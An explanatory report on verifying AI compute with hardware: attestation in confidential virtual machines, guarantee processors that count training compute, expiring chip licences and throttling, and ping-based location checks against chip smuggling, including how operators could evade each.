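Several companies now use confidential virtual machines to answer AI requests that they should not be able to read. Gloria Z finds that the designs of Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil follow a similar pattern. The user's app checks the server's attestation, opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE and only then sends the question. The companies also publish material that lets outsiders examine the software, such as a *transparency log*, a public list of released versions that the companies can add to but cannot remove entries from without being detected.

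A log also protects individual users. Without one, a company could serve one journalist a version of its software that spies on them and serve everyone else the normal version. If the app rejects any version missing from the public log, the company has to publish the spying version too, and researchers may find it.

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on its own chips. In June 2026 it announced that it was extending the service to Google's data centres, where it uses Nvidia GPUs, Intel CPUs with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Nvidia confirms that its Blackwell GPUs handle part of this work. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* shows that the company does not consider the TEE sufficient by itself. It also calls for inspecting and restricting the operator's software outside the virtual machine. Components that could leak user data need attestation based on at least two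 independent vendors, and an append-only ledger records all the Google hardware in the fleet.

Apple says it will publish every binary (the finished program that the machine runs) and give researchers access to live servers in a special mode. It planned to phase in all the protections over the summer.

An auditor could use the same checks as a customer's phone. Gloria Z suggests that a company give treaty inspectors the right to request attestations from all its deployments, which would let them examine the software without seeing anyone's conversations. The services could then also serve as a basis for verification, and commercial demand would pay for much of the engineering. But the companies built these services to convince users that nobody reads their questions. A regulator also wants to know that the company follows a rule, which attestation can only partly show.

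### What a matching hash leaves open

Imagine a rule that a data centre may serve only one approved model, and must pass every request through a safety filter. The inspector requests an attestation, and the hash is the expected one. To conclude that the data centre follows the rule, the inspector needs four claims to be true:

- the processor loaded this code;
- nothing that affects the code's behaviour escaped measurement;
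- the code does what the rule requires; and
- no other workload ran elsewhere.

Attestation directly supports only the claim that the processor loaded this code, and only if the hardware is sound and nobody has stolen or misused the signing keys. The other three claims need different evidence.

A program's behaviour depends on more than its code. Suppose the filter reads a setting when it starts, and the operator can change that setting from "on" to "off". If the processor measured only the code, its report would be the same for both settings. The security firm Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's design and, according to Gloria Z, heavily emphasised gaps like this. Feature switches, environment variables (settings a program inherits from the system around it) and start-up options must also be measured if they affect the properties that users rely on. Gloria Z thinks such omissions are perhaps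 the most likely way for these systems to fail, because an attacker who finds one does not have to break any cryptography.

A hash of a model's weights can also fail to identify the model that runs. If a developer hashed the weights as a sorted list, to avoid revealing the model's structure, any model with the same numbers in different positions would have the same hash. Many systems also round the weights to fewer digits when they load them, to save memory, and a hash taken before this step does not cover the rounded weights.

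The launch measurement covers only what was loaded at launch. A running system receives data from outside, and a compromised kernel could replace programs or change settings without changing the measurement. Tinfoil's design reduces this problem by including a configuration file in the measurement. A small program runs first, enforces the file's requirements, collects the GPUs' attestations and adds the results to the signed report. This helps connect the launch with what happens afterwards, though a flaw in the kernel could still break that connection.

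A TEE does not stop the program inside it from sending data out. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs an AI assistant in a TEE at Amazon and confirms that the right software loaded. The assistant sends its prompts to a model at Anthropic, as its programmers intended. The TEE prevents Amazon from reading the prompts, but Anthropic still receives them.

Somebody therefore has to establish what the code does, usually by reading it. The inspector first needs to know that the source code corresponds to the measured binary. This is hard to confirm because two people who build the same source code often get slightly different files, for instance if their tools differ, and then the hashes don't match. A *reproducible build* fixes every tool and library so that anyone can produce the identical file. Where this is not possible, developers often rely on a building service that signs a statement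 about what it built, and the inspector must trust that service too.

Even with the right source code, the inspector could overlook a mistake in the filter, or the filter could fail on a request its developers did not expect. The model is even harder to check, because the inspector cannot tell how it will behave by reading its billions of weights. Nvidia makes a similar point about legal compliance in its FAQ, where it says that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself".

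### An embassy on the operator's machine

Companies may refuse to show inspectors their *inference engine*, the software that runs the model, because they have spent heavily on making it fast. A design called *sealed computation* is meant to make this inspection unnecessary. It runs the company's secret program in the same TEE as a small open-source program, the "embassy", which controls the company's program and can cut off its connections. The user has to trust only the embassy and the system beneath it.

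The user encrypts a question with two keys, one from the company's program and one from the embassy, so the company's program cannot read it alone. To get the embassy's key, the company's program has to request to be sealed off. The embassy blocks the program's network connections, releases the key and signs a statement with the time. The company's program computes its answer and sends the embassy a hash of it. The embassy reopens the connections and signs a second statement that includes this hash. The company's program could not get help from another computer before it was sealed off, because it could not yet read the question, and it could not change the answer afterwards, because it had already committed to the hash. The user therefore learns that the answer came from inside the sealed machine.

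Blocking incoming data is enough for this purpose. Keeping a secret requires a stricter seal, because a program that cannot send anything now could store the question and send it later. To prevent this, the embassy can reset the program's memory after the computation to a copy from just before the seal. In the biology test, this would let the institute protect its questions without reading the company's inference engine, as long as only the score left the machine.

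The signed statements establish that the work took no longer than the sealed period and used no more than the hardware in the machine. But the company's program could have spent most of that time idle, or returned a stock reply without running the model.

A real embassy also has trusted people on foreign ground, in a building that the host state has agreed not to enter, and they can certify documents for their government. But an ambassador can notice and report strange behaviour by the neighbours, whereas the embassy program checks only what its programmers thought of. A host state that broke into an embassy would face a diplomatic crisis and perhaps a raid on its own embassy abroad. A data centre operator trying to break into the program faces only the hardware's defences, unless a law or treaty adds a penalty. The operator can also stop the program at any moment by switching off the machine,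 and the user may not be able to tell this from an ordinary fault.

### The virtual machine next door

All of this evidence concerns only the virtual machine that signed the report. The operator could start another one with a forbidden model and no filter. Because the TEE isolates the two machines from each other, an inspector who requested an attestation from the first would still find nothing wrong.

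GPUs make this somewhat harder to hide. In the modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, a virtual machine does not share its GPUs, so a second virtual machine has to use other GPUs or use the same ones at another time. An inspector with a complete list of the GPUs could ask for a current report on every one at unpredictable times, but no TEE can establish that the list is complete.

Small omissions matter. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator diverts 1% of them, those 100 GPUs perform 10¹⁷ operations a second and take about 116 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed. Finding such workloads takes other evidence, such as records of power use and network traffic.

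In full confidential mode, Nvidia switches off the GPU's performance counters, which record how busy its parts are, because they could reveal what the program is doing. The risk is realistic, since CounterSEVeillance, an attack on AMD's confidential virtual machines, recovered secrets from counters of this kind. The counters would also help an inspector look for undeclared work, so a regulator that wants them needs a component that can read the detailed counters and release only a total.

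## What can a second processor measure or forbid? Security coprocessors

A component that reads an AI chip's detailed performance counters and releases only a total would be a security coprocessor. Most computers already contain at least one security coprocessor. The least powerful kind, the trusted platform module (TPM), only keeps a record. Others can stop a machine from starting with unapproved firmware. The guarantee processor in the flexHEG proposal would watch an AI chip's traffic while the chip works and could block that traffic.

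### From keeping records to refusing firmware

A TPM is usually a small chip on the motherboard. At start-up, the main processor sends it a hash of each piece of software before running that software. The TPM combines the hashes in registers, using the same formula as a TEE's measured launch, and signs the registers' contents when a verifier asks. It can also *seal* a key, encrypting it and later decrypting it only if the registers hold particular values. Many laptops protect their disks this way. If someone has changed the start-up software, the register values differ and the disk stays locked until the owner enters a recovery key.

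Everything in the TPM's record comes from the main processor. If the first start-up code sent false hashes, the TPM would sign them, so the root of trust has to include that code. The TPM also cannot monitor or stop the programs that run later.

A controller that enforces secure boot has more power, because it can refuse to start the machine. AI chips already contain processors that do this kind of work. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores. Some of them form the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver and can access everything in the GPU, including its memory.

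But a signature check decides only which firmware starts. Genuine firmware will run a forbidden training job just as well as a permitted one, so enforcing a rule about workloads requires a coprocessor that keeps operating after start-up. Amazon's Nitro system uses network cards this way for a different purpose. The cards take over security-sensitive tasks from the server's main processor and keep customers' virtual machines apart.

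### How a guarantee processor would count

*flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early sketch of the proposal, describes a "compliance processor" that every program must pass through before the main processor can load it. Petrie and Aarne call such a checkpoint an *interlock*. In their design, all data and instructions enter the AI chip through the interlock, and a tamper-protected enclosure keeps the owner from adding another route. Engineers can treat the AI chip as a black box, so they could adapt the interlock to different makers' chips fairly quickly.

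Suppose a rule limits any training run to 10²⁵ operations. A developer could claim that 80% of its data centre serves customers when the whole building is training one model, or describe one long run as several unrelated ones. The guarantee processors would instead track how much computation could have influenced each result:

1. The operator switches each AI chip off and on again, which clears earlier work from its memory. The guarantee processor picks a new session number and sets its count to zero.
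2. While the chip works, the guarantee processor counts its operations. It can use the chip's performance counters, examine the programs that the chip runs, or estimate the number from power use.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor puts its log in front. The log lists every chip whose work could have influenced the data, with a count for each. Cryptographic authentication prevents anyone from altering it on the way.
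4. The receiving guarantee processor merges this log with its own. It adds any chips missing from its list, and for chips already on the list it keeps the higher count.
5. If the next operation would take the total over the limit, the guarantee processor blocks it.
6. When the finished model leaves the system, the guarantee processor signs a certificate. This can contain the full log or just the statement that the total is below 10²⁵.

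Separate counts for each chip prevent double counting. Say chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With the log, A receives the entries "A: 2,000" and "B: 1,000". It already has the entry for itself, so it adds only B's and gets the correct total of 3,000.

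Each log entry takes about 28 bytes, so a list of a million chips fills roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips in a training run typically exchange. A full description of every calculation would be much bigger. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 chips would add a gigabyte to it every second.

Data from outside the system are harder to deal with. A developer could stop a run just below the limit, save the half-trained model and bring it back later disguised as training data for a "new" run. The guarantee processor would therefore log a hash of all outside data, and an auditor could confirm that the data with this hash were really written by people. Alternatively, the system could accept only data whose hash someone had published months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs with nine waits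 between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30.)

The log also omits some work that contributes only indirectly. If a hundred chips each try to solve a practice problem and only one passes on its answer, the log includes only that chip's attempts.

A verifier who distrusts the AI chip could have the guarantee processor repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to match the computing power of one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell GPU, which would let it check about 0.5% of the work. Even at that rate, if an owner falsified 1,000 separate results, the sample would have only about a 1 in 185 chance of missing them all.

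The same records could also support a claim that something did not happen. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting. In 30 days, 20,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second can do about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If signed records of work and idle time account for 99% of this capacity, at most 5.2 × 10²³ operations remain for a hidden run. The method works only for chips that have a guarantee processor.

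People compare a guarantee processor to an inspector who lives at a plant, watches everything that goes through the gate and can close it. The owner may prefer the processor, because an inspector remembers trade secrets and might disclose them. But an inspector who noticed a new cable to the building next door would ask where it went, while the processor cannot detect anything outside its own enclosure. Inspectors also differ from one another, whereas guarantee processors running the same software share its bugs, so an owner who finds a bug can exploit it on every chip.

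### Firmware, retrofit or new chip

The quickest way to add a guarantee processor would be to write new firmware for processors already in AI chips, such as the small cores on Nvidia's GPUs. These processors have direct access to the chip's state, and signals that never leave a chip are hard to tamper with. However, the chipmaker would have to cooperate and sign the firmware, and outsiders would find a proprietary chip difficult to audit.

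A retrofit would add or replace a part in existing servers. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, because traffic between servers already passes through it and owners can swap it. Amazon uses its own cards in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. But GPUs in the same rack exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network card. To monitor computation within a rack, the card would have to read the GPUs' memory, and a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify what it reads. If integration is easy, Petrie and Aarne think firmware or a retrofit could be in use within two to four years.

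A guarantee processor built into the AI chip would have the best access and security, but it would also have to handle far more data. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory and 128 gigabytes a second over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all the memory traffic would take about 11% of the chip's computing power, while encrypting the external connection would take only 0.5%.

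By one estimate, manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs, and older chips would stay useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the new chips would replace the older ones between mid-2030 and late 2034.

Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for this decade's big data centres. Even by their optimistic estimate, that date can no longer be met. A prototype measures power use, but Ansari found in April 2026 that nobody had yet fabricated the full design or tested it against physical attacks. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has proposed a three-year programme costing about $30 million to develop a mature prototype, which industry would then turn into a product.

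### Three places to put the meter

The cheapest way to meter compute is to use a chip's existing performance counters. The H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power use, and extra logic could compare their readings with a licensed maximum. But engineers designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari therefore considers this approach the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat. The counters are also unavailable in Nvidia's full confidential mode.

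Petrie's off-switch would instead rely on thousands of small circuits, or *security blocks*, each with its own meter. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or data routing. The block's allowance starts at zero when the power comes on, rises when the block receives a valid licence, and falls with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the function stops and the chip can no longer compute correctly. To get around the system, an owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

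The blocks should take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks then contain 400 million transistors, which is indeed 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. (The share of the chip's area will be similar if the blocks are as densely packed as the rest.)

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block may be too few once designers add protection against voltage glitches and against attackers who extract secrets by measuring power use. The main version of the block needs less protection against power measurements because it only checks signatures and contains no secret key. Even blocks three times as large would use only 1.5% of the chip's transistors. Fitting thousands of blocks into the chip's layout may be a bigger problem, and Petrie acknowledges that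 this could complicate the design.

| | Existing counters | Guarantee processor | Embedded security blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it meters | One chip's operations, traffic and power | The work of all chips that contributed to a result | The operations that each block controls |
| How it could stop work | New firmware or logic would have to enforce a maximum | It blocks data or instructions | It switches off essential functions |
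| Main weakness | Firmware can access the counters | Everything depends on one component, which may slow the traffic | It doesn't add up work across chips |
| Status | In use for debugging | Design, with a prototype for measuring power | Design |

Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements.

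The Institute for Progress compares these meters to the odometer. Before cars had odometers, buyers worried that a used car was in worse condition than the seller admitted, and an honest seller could not prove otherwise. The comparison explains well why a developer might want a meter. But a training run, unlike a car journey, can involve thousands of devices. Meta used 16,000 GPUs to train Llama 3. Readings from individual chips reveal little about a run unless someone can tell which ones come from the same run. And as with a car, the owner has physical possession of the meter and may gain from a false reading.

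### A permission that runs out

An operating licence uses the meter to limit how much a chip can compute. If an authority permits 10²¹ operations on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ a second at full speed, the licence lasts 10²¹/10¹⁵ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, at that speed. If the chip averages 40% of full speed, the licence lasts about 29 days.

Koopmanschap and Barten note that the limit could also apply to operations per second. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes licences that contain a budget and an expiry date. The budget has to be in a unit that hardware can meter, such as operations, running time or tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

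A licence for one chip does not limit the total computation in a training run. If 20,000 chips are each licensed for 10²¹ operations, together they can perform 2 × 10²⁵ in 11.6 days, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. To limit the total, the authority would have to add up the licences it issues to each owner, or guarantee processors would have to add up the operations the chips perform.

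In Petrie's design, renewal works like this:

1. Each security block generates a random 128-bit nonce. The chip collects the nonces and passes them to its owner, who sends them to the authority.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for each nonce, possibly with HSMs that several states control.
3. The owner loads the licences into the chip, which passes each one to the right block.
4. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance. Because it then generates a new nonce, the old licence will not work again.

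The chip needs no internet connection, since a courier could carry the nonces and licences on a storage device. But the owner of an isolated data centre may not want to send anything out. The nonces for 10,000 blocks would take up 160 kilobytes per chip (Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes fits a chip with several hundred blocks). Nonces look random, so the owner could not easily tell if someone had hidden stolen data in them.

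A licence with an expiry date could avoid this, because the chip doesn't have to send a nonce first. The authority's licences could arrive through a *data diode*, a one-way connection. To enforce the expiry date, the chip would need a clock that its owner cannot turn back, and the *flex HEGs memo* includes one protected by tamper detection. Petrie and Aarne also consider counting the chip's working cycles instead of time. An owner could then secretly leave chips unused and save up their allowance, so Petrie and Aarne suggest also requiring usage reports.

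In every version, the chip stops when its permission expires, so its owner gains nothing by blocking messages from the authority. Expiry also stops a stolen chip kept in a shielded room, where those messages cannot reach it.

Short licences give the authority quicker control but make more work for the operator. A licence can also require a minimum version of the rules, so an owner who ignores an update eventually loses permission. With three-month licences, that could take up to three months. Restarts also add work in Petrie's design, because the allowance returns to zero whenever the power goes off. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days of its Llama 3 training run. Not all of them would have required switching chips off, but an operator would want spare chips with current licences.

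A chip stops automatically when its permission expires, whether its owner has broken a rule or the courier bringing the renewal is late. Permit offices also give permission for a limited time and on conditions, but an official can grant an extra week after hearing an explanation, and a factory whose permit has expired keeps running until someone comes to close it.

Some of this technology is already on the market as Intel On Demand, which lets customers unlock extra features on certain server processors after buying them. Intel documents an attestation service that authenticates the On Demand hardware and checks its firmware measurements. However, a state would have reason to put much more effort into defeating an operating licence than a customer would into defeating On Demand, because the state might gain a forbidden AI model rather than some extra processor features.

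### Slowing down instead of stopping

A chip without a current licence could also keep running at reduced speed. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which GPUs fall back to 1% of their normal performance. One such chip would take more than three years to perform the 10²¹ operations in the earlier example. But a data centre with 20,000 of them would have the computing power of 200 normal chips, and could reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict treaty limit proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 58 days.

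The fallback therefore has to restrict both how many chips work together and how fast they run. In one version of Petrie and colleagues' proposed baseline ruleset, unlicensed chips could work in small clusters with a slow connection to the outside. Authorities could also sign particular workloads as safe, such as running a well-known model with its safeguards on. Many chips used only to serve customers might then never need a licence.

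However, slow connections are becoming a less reliable barrier. Ansari mentions INTELLECT-1, a model trained on widely separated machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A loophole in the baseline ruleset would also be hard to close, because nobody could force owners to install the fix.

Engineers still have to decide which part of the chip to slow. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated several options on a model of Nvidia's A100. Reducing a shared cache (fast memory on the chip) to an eighth of its size cut performance by up to 80% while a language model was reading a prompt, but had almost no effect while it was writing an answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed writing but had little effect on reading. A chip would need both restrictions to slow both kinds of work.

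The circuits would be small, and the chip would settle at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. Ma and Forzani mainly want to gain time to investigate an AI model that behaves suspiciously, and an 80% cut could be enough for this. But an owner trying to evade a limit could make up for the cut by using five times as many chips.

### A switch that someone else could use

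NVIDIA rejects off-switches altogether, arguing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that they create "single points of failure". It compares them to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that let officials decrypt conversations. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip. NVIDIA also rejects the comparison with remote wipe on phones, because that feature is optional and under the user's control.

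The Clipper Chip is an imperfect precedent for operating licences, because a licence does not let anyone read the owner's data. The warning about a single point of failure is more convincing. Thousands of security blocks make it hard to disable the off-switch, but they may all depend on the same signing key, which somebody could destroy. A design flaw in the blocks could also shut down chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

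Even if the system never failed, the authority could threaten to withhold licences over a trade dispute. The United States would currently hold most of this power, which Ansari expects many chip-importing states to find unacceptable. Requiring signatures from several states would make such threats harder, as would a baseline ruleset that guaranteed some computing whatever the authority decided. Petrie and colleagues liken the ruleset to a "bill of rights" because of this guarantee.

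The devices could also report how their owners use them without enforcing any rules. This would give nobody a new means of coercion, but a state that no longer cared about being caught could break the rules.

Petrie and colleagues describe a compromise, the *binding commitment*. An owner sets a rule on its own chips for a fixed period and cannot remove it early, and the chips can prove this to others. Two rival states could take turns, each committing a few more chips after the other did. If both promised to renew well before their commitments expired, a missed renewal would serve as a warning. This seems the best answer to the fear of coercion, because neither state gains control over the other's chips. A state that regretted its commitment would still have a strong reason to attack the hardware.

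### What a count leaves out

An accurate count does not show what a computation is for. An AI system searching a program for security holes can perform the same operations whether its owner wants to repair them or exploit them. For this reason, *Resourced Authority* leaves it to people, rather than the hardware, to judge whether an AI system did harm.

Meters can help distinguish broad types of work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. The owners of those data centres had no reason to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against owners who disguise it.

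A developer could also train several models separately, each within the limit, and then combine them into a larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect the combined system to perform worse than a single model trained with the same total compute, so a somewhat lower limit could compensate for this workaround.

Better algorithms are a more lasting problem for any fixed compute limit. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, after three years a run of 10²⁵ operations would achieve what once took 8 × 10²⁵. A developer can also improve a finished model by fine-tuning it, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, or by letting it work longer on each answer, which takes no further training.

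In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. A rule that counted only the small model's training would leave out the compute used to train the large one. The flexHEG log would include that compute, unless the answers left the system and came back without their log.

Regulators could lower the limit in a later licence or update. But Ansari cites research finding that a limit low enough to block attacks with small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses. Ansari concludes that regulators will have to keep adjusting compute limits and eventually add tests of what models can do.

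## Can these devices show where an AI chip is?

US export controls depend on which country a chip is in, unlike an operating licence, which works the same way everywhere. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these rules. Attestation alone doesn't show BIS where a chip is, because a genuine chip signs the same report in Shenzhen as in Singapore. Researchers therefore propose estimating its location from how long the signed reply takes to arrive.

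### How many chips have gone astray

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he did, regretfully, believe smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips in them. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) contrasts the two statements and also cites Nvidia's accounts for fiscal 2025. The company billed 18% of its revenue that year to customers in Singapore, but shipments there came to less than 2%, which suggests that invoices are a poor guide to where chips went.

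Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten schemes, but these give only a minimum. Researchers have to model the rest, and their results depend heavily on the share of smuggling they assume goes undetected. If the known cases added up to 50,000 chips, for instance, assuming that half of all smuggled chips went undetected would give a total of 100,000, while assuming 90% would give 500,000.

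Other figures cover parts of the trade. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* mentions $2.5 billion in sales of smuggled chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes into China, including purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and a $4.6 billion chip importer that US officials were already examining.

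Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US investigators secretly placed ordinary location trackers in some high-risk shipments. A hidden tracker needs no cooperation from the buyer, but it follows a box or a server rather than the chip itself, and officials have to choose the shipment in advance. A check that uses the chip's own key could in principle cover every exported chip for years.

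### From a delay to a distance

In *ping-based* location verification, trusted servers at known places, called landmarks, exchange timed messages with the chip:

1. A landmark sends the chip a fresh nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives and checks it against the chip's certificate.
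4. The verifier converts the delay into a maximum distance.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second. It has to go to the chip and back, so after a round trip of *t* seconds

distance ≤ 200,000 × *t* / 2 km.

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the responder within 1,000 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. With several landmarks, each reply time sets the radius of a circle around its landmark, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

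The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply. A 30-millisecond delay raises the limit by 3,000 km. But the owner cannot send the reply early, because the signature depends on a nonce that nobody can predict. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the key is nearby, while a slow one may be due to a distant chip, a congested network or a deliberate delay.

Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, faster than signals in fibre, so an owner with a chain of radio towers could reply within 10 milliseconds from almost 1,500 km away. A cautious verifier would use the higher speed.

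A verifier can set a tighter limit by assuming typical internet speeds, but an owner with a faster connection could then pass the check from farther away. Suppose ordinary traffic in some region effectively covers 100,000 km a second, and the verifier takes a 10-millisecond round trip to mean the chip is within 500 km. An owner could lease *dark fibre*, unused cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public network, and pass from nearly 1,000 km away. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives dark fibre as an example of how a technically capable owner could manipulate the results.

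Subtracting the chip's usual signing time creates a similar loophole. For every millisecond an owner could cut from the signing, the chip could be 100 km farther away than it seemed. Subtracting nothing is safer, though it gives a looser limit on the chip's distance.

### Ruling out one country

A loose limit on a chip's location is often enough for export controls. IAPS distinguishes finding a chip anywhere in the world from the easier problem of showing that it is not in a restricted country. Sanya, at the southern tip of China's Hainan island, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore within 13 milliseconds, it cannot be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland, even if its owner has a perfect radio link.

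This is harder near borders. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, a round trip of 1.4 milliseconds at fibre speed. To show that it isn't in China, a chip in Hanoi would have to sign and send its reply to a local landmark within that time, and it might fail.

According to IAPS, the verifier could also record each chip's normal delay and look for sudden changes. A jump might mean somebody has moved the chip, though a change in the data centre's connections can also cause one.

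### The key and the chip

Timing the replies exposes an owner who relays challenges to a chip elsewhere, which ordinary attestation does not detect. The owner could leave a small computer in Singapore and have it forward each challenge to a GPU in Shenzhen, which would return a valid signature. Shenzhen is 2,600 km away, so forwarding adds a round trip of at least 26 milliseconds in fibre, and the reply arrives too late.

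This works only if the key exists nowhere else. If the owner extracts it, a laptop in Singapore can pass every test while the GPU runs in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel therefore want to replace the key with a fingerprint of the GPU itself. A key in a separate secure element causes a similar problem, because the delay then shows only where the element is.

A less skilled smuggler can keep the chip offline. A missing reply doesn't prove that a chip was smuggled, since honest owners also have chips that are broken, in storage or deliberately isolated, but it can still be a valuable lead. Suppose smugglers have taken 10,000 of a million exported chips and kept them all offline, and 2% of the others are silent for innocent reasons. The verifier would get no reply from about 29,800 chips. An investigator who picked one of these at random would have about a one in three chance of finding a smuggled chip,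 compared with one in a hundred when picking from all the exported chips. The odds would be better still if many of the silent chips had gone to the same buyer.

### What CSET compared

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University, judged possible tracking methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and three kinds of geolocation, which use satellites, network connections or timed replies.

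Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. For example, a smuggler could provide a video of somebody else's server room.

The 2024 figures from IAPS show why precision alone is a poor guide:

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning, such as GPS | 3 to 100 m | Equipment for about $200 can fake the signals, and reception indoors is unreliable |
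| Nearby phone masts or wifi routers | 50 to 500 m | It relies on insecure infrastructure and usually needs an added antenna |
| Timed replies | 10 to 1,000 km | It needs a well-placed network of secure landmarks |

The first two rely on the owner's equipment to report what it receives. Timed replies are much less precise, but the verifier measures them with its own clock.

The CSET researchers compared inspections with timed replies in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would probably detect. Inspections did not find more chips per dollar than timed replies in any scenario.

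The ranking is clear, but a method that comes first in every such comparison can still miss most of the smuggled chips. The simulation also needs assumptions about smugglers, and researchers know only about those who have been caught. Feldgoise says that evading the checks would raise smugglers' costs and might deter some of them, but that the number deterred is "unknowable".

The researchers expect location checks to help enforcement, but they write that "significant shortcomings" limit the checks' effectiveness and net value and have had too little attention. They recommend a central system of timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads. At first, companies could choose their own method. After a test period, BIS could require the method that worked best or continue to let companies choose.

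Somebody also has to know where each chip is meant to be, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. CSET therefore proposes that a single body track each chip's intended location through every resale, in effect running a chip registry. CSET also proposes that an independent organisation certified by BIS operate the landmarks, because a chip maker would have a conflict of interest in looking for violations among its own customers.

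### Why one estimate was under a million dollars

CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". Two years earlier, IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

The two assessments cover different amounts of work. IAPS considered software for chips that already have the necessary hardware, plus enough landmarks to show that a chip is outside a restricted country. It suggested that chip companies begin with chips at particularly high risk of diversion. CSET assessed a permanent enforcement system with secure central servers, a certified operator, records of every resale, and inspectors who travel to investigate.

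Sending a few hundred bytes to each of millions of chips costs almost nothing. Most of the additional cost probably comes from paying people to find out why some chips did not reply. In the example above, innocent failures to reply, at a rate of 2%, produced nearly 20,000 false leads. The IAPS figure is closer to the cost of a pilot project.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia now has software that does part of this job. In December 2025, Nvidia described it as an optional service for monitoring GPU health and said that its chips contain no hardware tracking technology. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the service, now called Fleet Intelligence. It described the service as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits.

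The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends Nvidia data such as temperature, power use and errors, but cannot change the server's settings. It also collects the GPU's attestation daily or on demand, and Nvidia checks the attestation to confirm that the GPU is genuine and has the expected firmware.

The evidence about location is weaker. Nvidia explains in its technical introduction that customers can view their GPUs by "compute zone", a group of machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. By itself, an enrolled location is only what the customer has declared. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. That would be a real test if the GPU itself signed each timed reply,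 but Nvidia's introduction describes no such exchange. If only the agent replied, the delay would show where the computer running it is, and the owner controls that computer.

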